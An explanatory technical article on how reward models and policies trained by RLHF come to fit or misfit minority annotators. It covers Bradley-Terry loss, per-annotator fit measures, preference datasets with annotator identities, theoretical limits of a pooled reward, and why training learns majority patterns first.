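# How fit to minority annotators changes during reward model training and policy optimization

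## What does it mean for a model to fit a minority annotator?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. These annotators often disagree. Some want a short answer where most want a long one, and some want a refusal where others want help. The usual procedure still combines everyone's judgments into a single score and trains one model to produce answers that score highly. That model may suit a dissenting annotator well, badly or not at all, and how well it suits them can change during training as the score and the model change.

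### From comparisons to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, so that its responses score highly. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to optimize the policy.

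A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. If annotators disagree about which response is better, the two responses form a contested pair. The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\theta(y \mid x)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. To connect these numbers with choices, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

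$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - r_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

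Here $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected. The margin is the score of $y_c$ minus the score of $y_r$. At a margin of 0, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. At a margin of −2, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Lambert writes that most developers train on the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting.

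The formula has no term for the annotator. When two annotators prefer different responses in the same pair, their labels push the same margin in opposite directions, which limits how well one shared score can fit both. The reward model can treat them differently only if something in its input indicates who the annotator is, such as the prompt's language or topic. Minority annotators whose judgments the model can separate from the others' in this way form a distinguishable minority.

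To train the policy $\pi$, developers sample prompts, let the policy respond, score the responses and adjust the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. In the right-hand term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before optimization, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A larger KL weight $\beta$ penalizes this movement more, which keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ even when moving further would increase the reward. Direct preference optimization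 (DPO), a common alternative, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Few labels, dissenting labels, small groups

People use "minority" for annotators who supply few labels, who dissent, or who belong to a small demographic group. These traits often occur together in practice, but they don't have to. For example, four people might together supply 1,000 labels, all on pairs of one long response and one short one.

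| Annotator | Labels | Always chooses | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | long | 34 |
| Ben | 300 | long | 71 |
| Carla | 280 | short | 29 |
| Dan | 20 | long | 41 |

A model that learns "longer is better" from the other labels fits Dan perfectly, even though he is a rare annotator. It also fits Ben, the only pensioner in the pool. It does not fit Carla, even though she supplied more than a quarter of the data and is not in a small age group. Her judgments differ systematically from those of most other annotators in the dataset, which is the sense of "minority" that matters most for training.

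The same distinctions appear in real datasets. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran report in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that the 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social media posts with hate speech labels, supplied about 4,800 labels each on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 3,200. A low label count there doesn't indicate whether an annotator dissented. Demographic traits are also an unreliable guide to an annotator's preferences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot answers they preferred. They found wide variation within every country on two broad scales of values (traditional against secular, and security against self-expression), but the scales accounted for little of the variation between countries. Knowing only that an annotator was Brazilian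 would have revealed little about that person's choices.

The word "systematically" also matters, because careless annotators also disagree with the majority. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements in two preference datasets by cause and found that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of them. This is good evidence against treating disagreement as mere error, but weaker evidence that annotators form stable groups, since the same person may prefer detail one day and brevity the next.

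### Measures of fit

Davani and colleagues set out annotations as a matrix, with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. Most cells are empty, because nobody labels everything. Measures of fit to a person run down a column. For an annotator $a$ who judged $n_a$ pairs, with margins $m_1, \dots, m_{n_a}$ on that person's own choices,

$$\text{accuracy}_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[m_i > 0], \qquad \text{log loss}_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_i -\log\sigma(m_i).$$

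Per-annotator accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Per-annotator log loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on that annotator's labels alone, and it also depends on how confident the model is. The average margin gives similar information in units of reward.

Other measures compare distributions across annotators on each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models together and compares, for each pair, the share of models that score a response higher with the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. With a single reward model, its predicted probability can replace the share of models. The annotators can be the whole pool or any group within it.

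The measures can give conflicting results for the same stretch of training. Suppose an early checkpoint of the reward model gives the long response a probability of 55%, and a later one gives it 72%, the share of long choices among the 1,000 labels.

| Measure | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Carla's log loss | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Carla's average margin | −0.20 | −0.94 |
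| Squared gap to Carla's choices | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Squared gap to the pool's choices | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The model's accuracy on Carla's choices did not change, but its log loss on them rose well above 0.69, the value it would get by giving each option a 50% probability. Over the same steps, the model came to match the pool perfectly. A claim that minority fit improved or worsened therefore means little unless it specifies which measure was used and whose choices were measured.

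A natural way to measure a policy's fit to a group is to compare the answers it produces with the answers the group would want. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) scored a model's answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions and averaged the absolute gaps between those scores and a country's published scores. This measures fit to a national average, so the model's fit to a dissenter within the country could worsen even as the average gap shrinks.

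Small samples make fit harder to measure. With $n$ votes per pair and a true share $p$, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected squared gap of $p(1-p)/n$ between its predicted share and the observed share, or 0.047 for four votes and a 75–25 split. Coarse summaries can hide differences between groups entirely. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 2,885 pairs on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, but both groups' choices produced the same ranking of the six language models compared.

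### Three clocks

Researchers can track fit against reward model steps, policy steps or KL divergence. A reward model step is one update on a batch of comparisons. Developers usually go through the data only once, so the number of steps also indicates how much of it the model has been trained on. A policy step is one update of the policy, made after the reward model is finished, so anything the reward model failed to learn about an annotator stays missing throughout policy training.

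Policy steps are a poor way to compare runs, because a run with a high learning rate or a small $\beta$ moves further from the starting policy in the same number of updates. Researchers therefore often plot results against KL divergence from the starting policy, and Lambert describes much work on RLHF as a study of how to spend a "KL budget". If the starting policy splits its answers to a prompt evenly between two responses, moving to a 90–10 split gives a KL divergence of 0.37 nats, and moving to 99–1 gives 0.64. A policy can therefore almost stop giving a response to one prompt with only a small increase in KL divergence. KL divergence is also the usual axis for plotting overoptimization, the stage at which the learned reward still rises while a more trusted score falls.

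### Datasets that show who disagreed

Following an annotator along any of these clocks takes data in which that annotator can be found. Few public preference datasets qualify.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Votes per pair | Annotator identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | yes |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 4 | yes |
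| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | not released | 3 to 5 | no |
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | no |

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants born in 75 countries to talk with language models about subjects of their own choosing and rate each response on a slider. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous profile. Participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same pair of responses, and disagreement over a pair can't be observed directly. The median participant supplied 19 comparisons. With so few, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is one reason to report on groups instead of individuals. The sample also leans white, Western and educated.

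Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, has a median of 67 comparisons per annotator and many shared prompts. It was also designed to address a lack of variety in the responses being compared, which adding annotators would not fix. When the researchers sampled four responses from a language model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of sets contained at least one response with traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised that to 60%. When the response an annotator would have chosen is missing, their labels don't record the disagreement, so no measure of fit can detect it.

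In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports a pool of 227 annotators, which works out to about 184 labels per person, the most among the three datasets with annotator identities. HelpSteer2 originally came with only combined scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual votes for both datasets and counted 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as having diverging preferences. HelpSteer2 still lacks annotator identities, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so a researcher can measure distance to the vote on each pair but cannot follow a person from one pair to the next. PLURAL has roughly 500,000 comparisons, but language models wrote its prompts and responses from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries, and none of those people judged a response.

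### Why one pooled label per pair is not enough

Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, often a majority vote. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan had all voted on every pair, the majority label would have been "long" each time. A reward model could then reach 100% accuracy on data that leaves out Carla's votes, and no later analysis of its checkpoints could show how well it had fit them.

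Publishing the vote shares doesn't reveal whether there is a lasting minority view for a model to fit. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference on a pair. A 50–50 split fits equally well with two firm camps, a population in which everyone decides by whim, or one in which nobody has a preference but everyone must answer. Only the population with two camps has a lasting minority view. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that infinitely many mixtures of annotators produce the same vote shares, so they try only to match the shares, not to reconstruct the hidden groups behind them.

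Asking annotators the same question twice helps distinguish stable disagreement from random answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that persistent disagreement equals twice the gap between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator contradicts an earlier answer. If two groups of equal size hold firm, opposite views, different annotators disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the measure is 1. If everyone answers at random, both rates are one half and the measure is 0. The result is a theorem, so it does not depend on their experiments, which use only synthetic data.

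Repeated questions are expensive, but it can also be enough to know which labels on different pairs came from the same person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot recover the variance of preferences across annotators from anonymous data, however much of it there is. They then show that linking labels by annotator makes this possible. A column of the annotation matrix provides this link. Carla's 280 choices show a consistent preference for short answers even if she never gets the same question twice.

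## What is the best fit a shared reward model can give a minority?

A checkpoint of the shared reward model may fit Carla badly because it hasn't yet learned her preference for short answers, or because further training would never teach it that preference. We can distinguish these cases by working out where training would end with unlimited data and steps. If the model would fit the minority well at that end point, a poor fit earlier in training is temporary.

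### A pair that splits annotators 80 to 20

Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer response A, 20% always prefer response B, and nothing in the prompt or the responses indicates who is judging. Let $d$ be the score of A minus the score of B. The average Bradley-Terry loss and its slope are

$$L(d) = -0.8\log\sigma(d) - 0.2\log\sigma(-d), \qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - 0.8.$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, or $d = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The model then gives A a probability of 80%, the same as its share of the votes.

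| Score gap $d$ | Predicted chance of A | Pooled log loss | Majority's log loss | Minority's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.574 | 0.474 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.513 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.223 | 1.609 |

At a gap of 0, the majority's labels push the gap up with a force of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the minority's push it down with a force of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. As the gap widens, the model predicts the majority's labels better, so those labels push less and the minority's push more. At 1.39 both forces equal 0.16, and the gap stops growing. The minority's labels therefore limit the gap but can't reverse it.

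On such a pair, every training step that lowers the pooled loss raises the minority's loss, and the model's accuracy on the minority's choices is 0% as soon as the gap is positive. The exception is a model that starts with a gap above 1.39, which would move back towards the minority. A group with share $s$ that always dissents ends with a log loss of $-\ln s$, which is 0.92 for a 40% minority and 2.30 for a 10% one, so any group smaller than half ends with a higher loss than a coin toss would give it.

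Majority-vote labels make this worse. Every label then favors A, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens. At a gap of 3, the minority's log loss would be 3.05. In practice, the gap stays finite because training ends.

### When the input identifies the minority

Now suppose that the dissenting 20% write their prompts in Portuguese and everyone else writes in English. The model can score A higher after English prompts and B higher after Portuguese ones, so the log loss of both groups can approach zero. Only training time, data and the model's capacity limit how well it fits this distinguishable minority, although it may well learn the majority's pattern first.

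Many real cases fall in between. For any input, the best score gap is the log-odds of that input's labels, so a group's share of the labels on similar prompts matters more than its share of the whole pool. If the same 20% supply 70% of the labels on prompts about religious fasting, the best scores on those prompts favor their choices. Their log loss there is 0.36, compared with 1.20 for the other annotators. This can happen more easily in a dataset such as PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, than in one where everyone judges the same prompts.

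*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. In the Anthropic HH dataset, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. While preparing an experiment, the researchers found that reward models trained on the combined data learned both standards, because harmful requests looked different from ordinary ones, which made the standard visible in the input. To hide it, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard.

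They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the relabeled mixture preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. The model could follow both standards when the prompt showed which one applied, but otherwise its preferences fell between them. The same mechanism applies to annotators, although the two standards here are not two groups of people.

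### Votes without strength

Even a model that matches the vote shares perfectly may serve a minority badly, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, while the low-income minority badly needs the information. Suppose that when the chatbot mentions the grant, 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value and the other 20% each gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units per user, but users vote 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, and the fitted score gap is again 1.39 in the majority's favor.

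The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations in which everyone values A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and the other half at −1. In the second, half value B at 1 and the other half at −3. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any deterministic method ranks them the same way for both. But B's average value is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, so B should rank above A in the first and below A in the second.

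With more than two responses, pooled training doesn't always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's count is its average chance of beating a response picked at random from the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as one half. Their example has three responses, which different annotators value as follows.

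| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average value, and it beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40. The fitted reward still ranks B first, because B beats C by 90 to 10. Minimizing the loss gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 54% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

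Here the shared reward ranks A and B in the same order as the 40% minority. Whether the reward matches a minority's preference thus depends partly on which other responses are in the data. The exact match with the Borda count requires uniformly sampled pairs and a model that can give each response any score. Real datasets compare only a few responses per prompt, so the theorem is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting how a particular model will rank its responses.

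### A lower bound on the mismatch

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a minimum on how far a pooled reward must be from the one a group would have chosen. They assume that the reward is linear, so that a response's score is the product of a parameter vector $\phi$ and a vector of the response's features. For a group $u$,

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

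- $\phi^*$ is the parameter vector that fits the pooled labels, and $\phi_u^*$ is the one that fits group $u$ alone. The left-hand side is the distance between them, which the researchers call the reward mismatch.
- $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback. As it shrinks, the bound rises.
- $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between its preferences and those of a reference group, minus the largest distance between the reference group and any other group. The distance used is total variation, which for a single pair is the difference between the groups' chances of choosing A. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is simply the distance between them.
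- $D$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. It converts a difference in probabilities into a difference in parameters.

The proof has two main steps. First, pooled training ends at the share-weighted average of the groups' preferences, which differs from group $u$'s preferences by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Second, moving the parameters by one unit changes a predicted probability by at most $4D$, so a difference in probabilities requires a difference in parameters. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels in the same proportions would not remove the mismatch.

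Suppose the majority chooses A 90% of the time and a 20% minority chooses it 10% of the time. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.8, and the pooled probability of A is 74%, which is 64 percentage points above the minority's. With $D = 1$, the bound is 0.16. If each response has a single feature, equal to 1 for A and −1 for B, the true mismatch is 1.62, about ten times the bound. The result shows that the mismatch can't be zero, but gives little information about its size. It is also uninformative for three groups that are equally far apart, because $\epsilon$ is then zero. And it assumes that one reward can reproduce the weighted average of everyone's preferences, which was impossible in the three-response example.

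### Changing the minority's share

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2 and simulated annotators, in which 80% of the preference data favored film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favored short ones. After training with a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

In a larger experiment with the language model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups, trained a reward model on each mixture, and optimized a policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the policy's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

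| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Accuracy weighted by share | Policy win rate, majority | Policy win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy came between 1:1 and 2:1. This fits the 80/20 example, in which the larger group determines which response scores higher and its exact share affects only by how much. The weighted column, calculated from the other two, is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. A developer who tracked only accuracy on the pooled data would not have noticed that the model had become less accurate than chance for the minority.

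The win rates are noisier because they come from 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But the minority's win rate fell by 7 to 8 points between 1:1 and 10:1 in all three pairs of groups tested. Each row is a separate, fully trained model, so the experiment measures the effect of the minority's share but doesn't show when during training the damage occurs.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

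Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to replace the shared reward model with several. They assign each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices, retrain each model on its assigned users, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle, a procedure known as expectation-maximization. With two simulated groups, every user was assigned correctly after the fourth round. The groups still share one policy, but at each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. This "max-min" rule gave the second group in each pair win rates of 60%, 56% and 56%, compared with 52%, 54% and 53% for a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups.

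The clustering test used equal numbers too, so it doesn't show whether the method would find a group that makes up one user in eleven. The method also requires a record of which labels came from the same user. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotators and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Finding the worst-off group is also a problem, because only score differences matter in reward model training, so which group appears worst off depends on how developers align the groups' scales.

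### What finished reward models do

Two studies of finished reward models show how far real models are from these limits. Both measure each model at only one point in time, so neither can distinguish a view the model had not yet learned from one it could never learn.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the probability each model gave to the response it favored. On a pair that splits annotators evenly, the best probability is 50%.

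| Training labels | Pairs with high agreement | Contested pairs | Strongly contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority vote | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| MultiPref, every label | 66.9% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| HelpSteer2, majority vote | 75.1% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 71.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |

The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs with high agreement. Training on every label reduced their confidence, as the 80/20 example predicts, but it did so on all kinds of pairs. Using small score gaps to pick out strongly contested pairs worked slightly worse than chance. A single score can express an even split with a gap of zero, so the limits of a shared score don't explain this result. The models had not learned which pairs divide people. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response were better at finding strongly contested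 pairs, with similar accuracy on individual labels. However, the researchers measured disagreement only on single pairs and did not follow any annotator from one pair to the next.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) looked at demographic groups instead. It used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 US opinion survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and respondents with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. The ranking was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

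These respondents did not label the models' training data, so a poor match doesn't mean that training overrode their votes. The measure also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. A model that scores all the answers almost the same gives each a similar probability, which can look like a good match to a divided public.

Yang also tried naming the group in the prompt, which could in principle make the hidden context visible to the model. This had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the description. The models Yang tested date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, also responds unhelpfully to demographic details. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that it gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. So a reward model can react to a group's name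 without having learned what its members prefer.

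## Why does training pick up majority patterns first?

A shared reward model usually fits the majority first, because the majority supplies most of the labels and so has the most influence on the early training steps. With enough training, the model can fit a distinguishable minority equally well. Most research on this learning order is about classifiers, where the minority is a rare class of images or words.

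### How groups share the gradient

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a group $g$ that supplies a share $s_g$ of the labels contributes

$$s_g \cdot \mathbb{E}_{i \in g}\big[(1-\sigma(m_i))\,\nabla_\theta m_i\big].$$

Here $m_i$ is the margin on label $i$, and $\nabla_\theta m_i$ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. The factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$ is the model's error, the probability it gives to the response the annotator rejected. A group's influence on the update therefore depends on its share of the labels and on how badly the model predicts them. At the start of training every error is about one half, so the group with more labels has more influence.

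The same data can be divided into groups in many ways, such as by language or by preference for short answers. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) points out that several minorities can exist at once, and that usually nobody knows which examples belong to them.

Suppose 90% of the labels come from English prompts, where annotators choose response A, and 10% come from Portuguese prompts, where they choose B. A's score minus B's score is $u$ on English prompts and $u+v$ on Portuguese prompts, so $u$ represents A's general advantage over B and $v$ is an adjustment for Portuguese. Both start at 0, and the step size is 1. In the table, a group's pull is its share of the labels times its error.

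| Step | Gap on English prompts | Gap on Portuguese prompts | English pull | Portuguese pull | Minority's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.361 | 0.059 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.298 | 0.064 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.254 | 0.068 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 1.67 | 1.06 | 0.143 | 0.074 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 2.15 | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.068 | 1.13 |
| 40 | 2.54 | −0.03 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.68 |

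In the first step, the English labels raise $u$ by 0.45, while the Portuguese labels lower both $u$ and $v$ by 0.05. The model then prefers A in both languages. The minority's loss keeps rising for nine steps, even though $v$ allows the model to treat the languages differently. By then the model predicts the English labels fairly well, so their updates are smaller, and the Portuguese labels begin to outweigh them on Portuguese prompts. The model ranks A first on English prompts after one step but takes about 40 to rank B first on Portuguese ones. If the language were hidden, there would be no $v$ to adjust, and the minority's loss would never come back down.

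The minority's loss rises at first because the groups share $u$. If each group had its own parameters, the minority's loss would fall from the first step, but slowly. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024) illustrates this with a simple quadratic loss, where each step multiplies a group's remaining error by one minus the product of the step size and the group's share. For small steps, learning time is therefore inversely proportional to the share, so a 10% group takes nine times as long to learn as a 90% group.

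### Learning time and singular values

Neural networks also learn their own internal features, which changes the calculation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) derive the order of learning for a simplified network of this kind in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They replace the input and most of the network with a freely trainable vector for each example. A shared matrix turns these vectors into class scores, and the loss is the squared error. Their main case has four classes, two with $R$ times as many examples as the other two.

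They start from a label matrix with a row for each class and a column for each example. Each column has a 1 in the row of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the column's average turns these entries into 3/4 and −1/4. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into components, each of which represents one distinction between classes. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the matrix a component accounts for. (It is unrelated to the function $\sigma(\cdot)$ above.)

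| Distinction | Weights on the four classes | Singular value | Value at $R=10$ | Relative learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two majority classes | $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, 0, 0$ | $\sqrt{R}$ | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Majority from minority | $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$ | $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| Between the two minority classes | $0, 0, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

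A singular value is the square root of the sum, over all examples, of the squared weight of each example's class. With ten examples in each majority class and one in each minority class, the distinction between the majority classes has a singular value of √(20 × ½) ≈ 3.16, and the distinction between the minority classes has a singular value of √(2 × ½) = 1.

Let $a_i(t)$ be the fraction of component $i$ that the model has learned by time $t$. If training starts from small parameters lined up with the components, each component grows independently:

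$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2\sigma_i\,a_i(1-a_i), \qquad \ln\frac{a_i(t)}{1-a_i(t)} = 2\sigma_i t - \ln\big(\sigma_i e^{2\delta}-1\big).$$

The parameters start at size $e^{-\delta}$. The log-odds in the second equation rise at a constant rate, so $a_i$ follows a sigmoid, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 1. It reaches one half at about $t = \delta/\sigma_i$, so learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value. At an imbalance ratio of 10, the distinction between the minority classes takes $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long to learn as the one between the majority classes. At a ratio of 100, it would take 10 times as long.

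The square root appears because imbalance speeds up only one of the two layers. Ten times as many examples push the shared matrix ten times as hard, but each example still updates its own vector alone. Since each layer's growth depends on the other's size, the two together grow $\sqrt{10}$ times as fast. The minority's delay is therefore shorter than in the quadratic model, where it would be tenfold, so the delay depends on the model as well as on the group's share.

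Zhao and Thrampoulidis then reweight the loss, multiplying each example's error by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of its class's frequency. At $R=10$, the model learns the distinctions within the majority and within the minority at the same time, and learns to separate majority from minority 13% later. Without reweighting, the slowest distinction takes 216% longer to learn than the fastest. Reweighting keeps this difference below 42% however large the imbalance.

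When a model fits every label exactly at convergence, reweighting makes no difference, because a weight has no effect on an error of zero. Reweighting does matter for a contested pair, because no single score gap can fit both the majority and minority labels. In the earlier 80/20 example, counting each minority label four times would move the best gap from 1.39 to 0, and it would stay there however long training continued.

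### The order in a real network

To see whether a real network follows this order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small image classifier on four classes of MNIST handwritten digits. Two classes had 100 training examples each and the other two had 10. The network separated the majority classes from each other by step 40, the majority from the minority by step 150, and the minority classes from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all these distinctions to a similar degree by step 70.

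The order matches the theory, but the timing does not match closely. Separating majority from minority should have taken 1.35 times as long as separating the majority classes from each other, but it took almost four times as long. The reweighted network classified the minority digits correctly from the start when they were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, but learned them more slowly when they were 2 and 3 and the majority digits were 0 and 1. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports a similar lag on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where minority accuracy later caught up.

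### The minority initial drop

Fit to a minority can also fall before it rises, as it did for the Portuguese labels in the table. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the "minority initial drop". They trained an image classifier on two classes, one with 60 times as many examples as the other. During the first pass through the data, recall (the share of a class's examples that the model identifies correctly) rose to 100% for the majority class and fell to zero for the minority class.

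They also derive when this happens. For small steps, a class's loss is sure to fall only if

$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two classes' gradients and $C$ is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of its own. With equal lengths, the condition fails only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. At a ratio of 60, any angle above about 91 degrees is enough to raise the minority's loss. In the Portuguese example the angle is 135 degrees and $C$ starts at 6.4, so the left-hand side is −3.5. The loss starts to fall once the majority's gradient has shrunk enough to make it positive.

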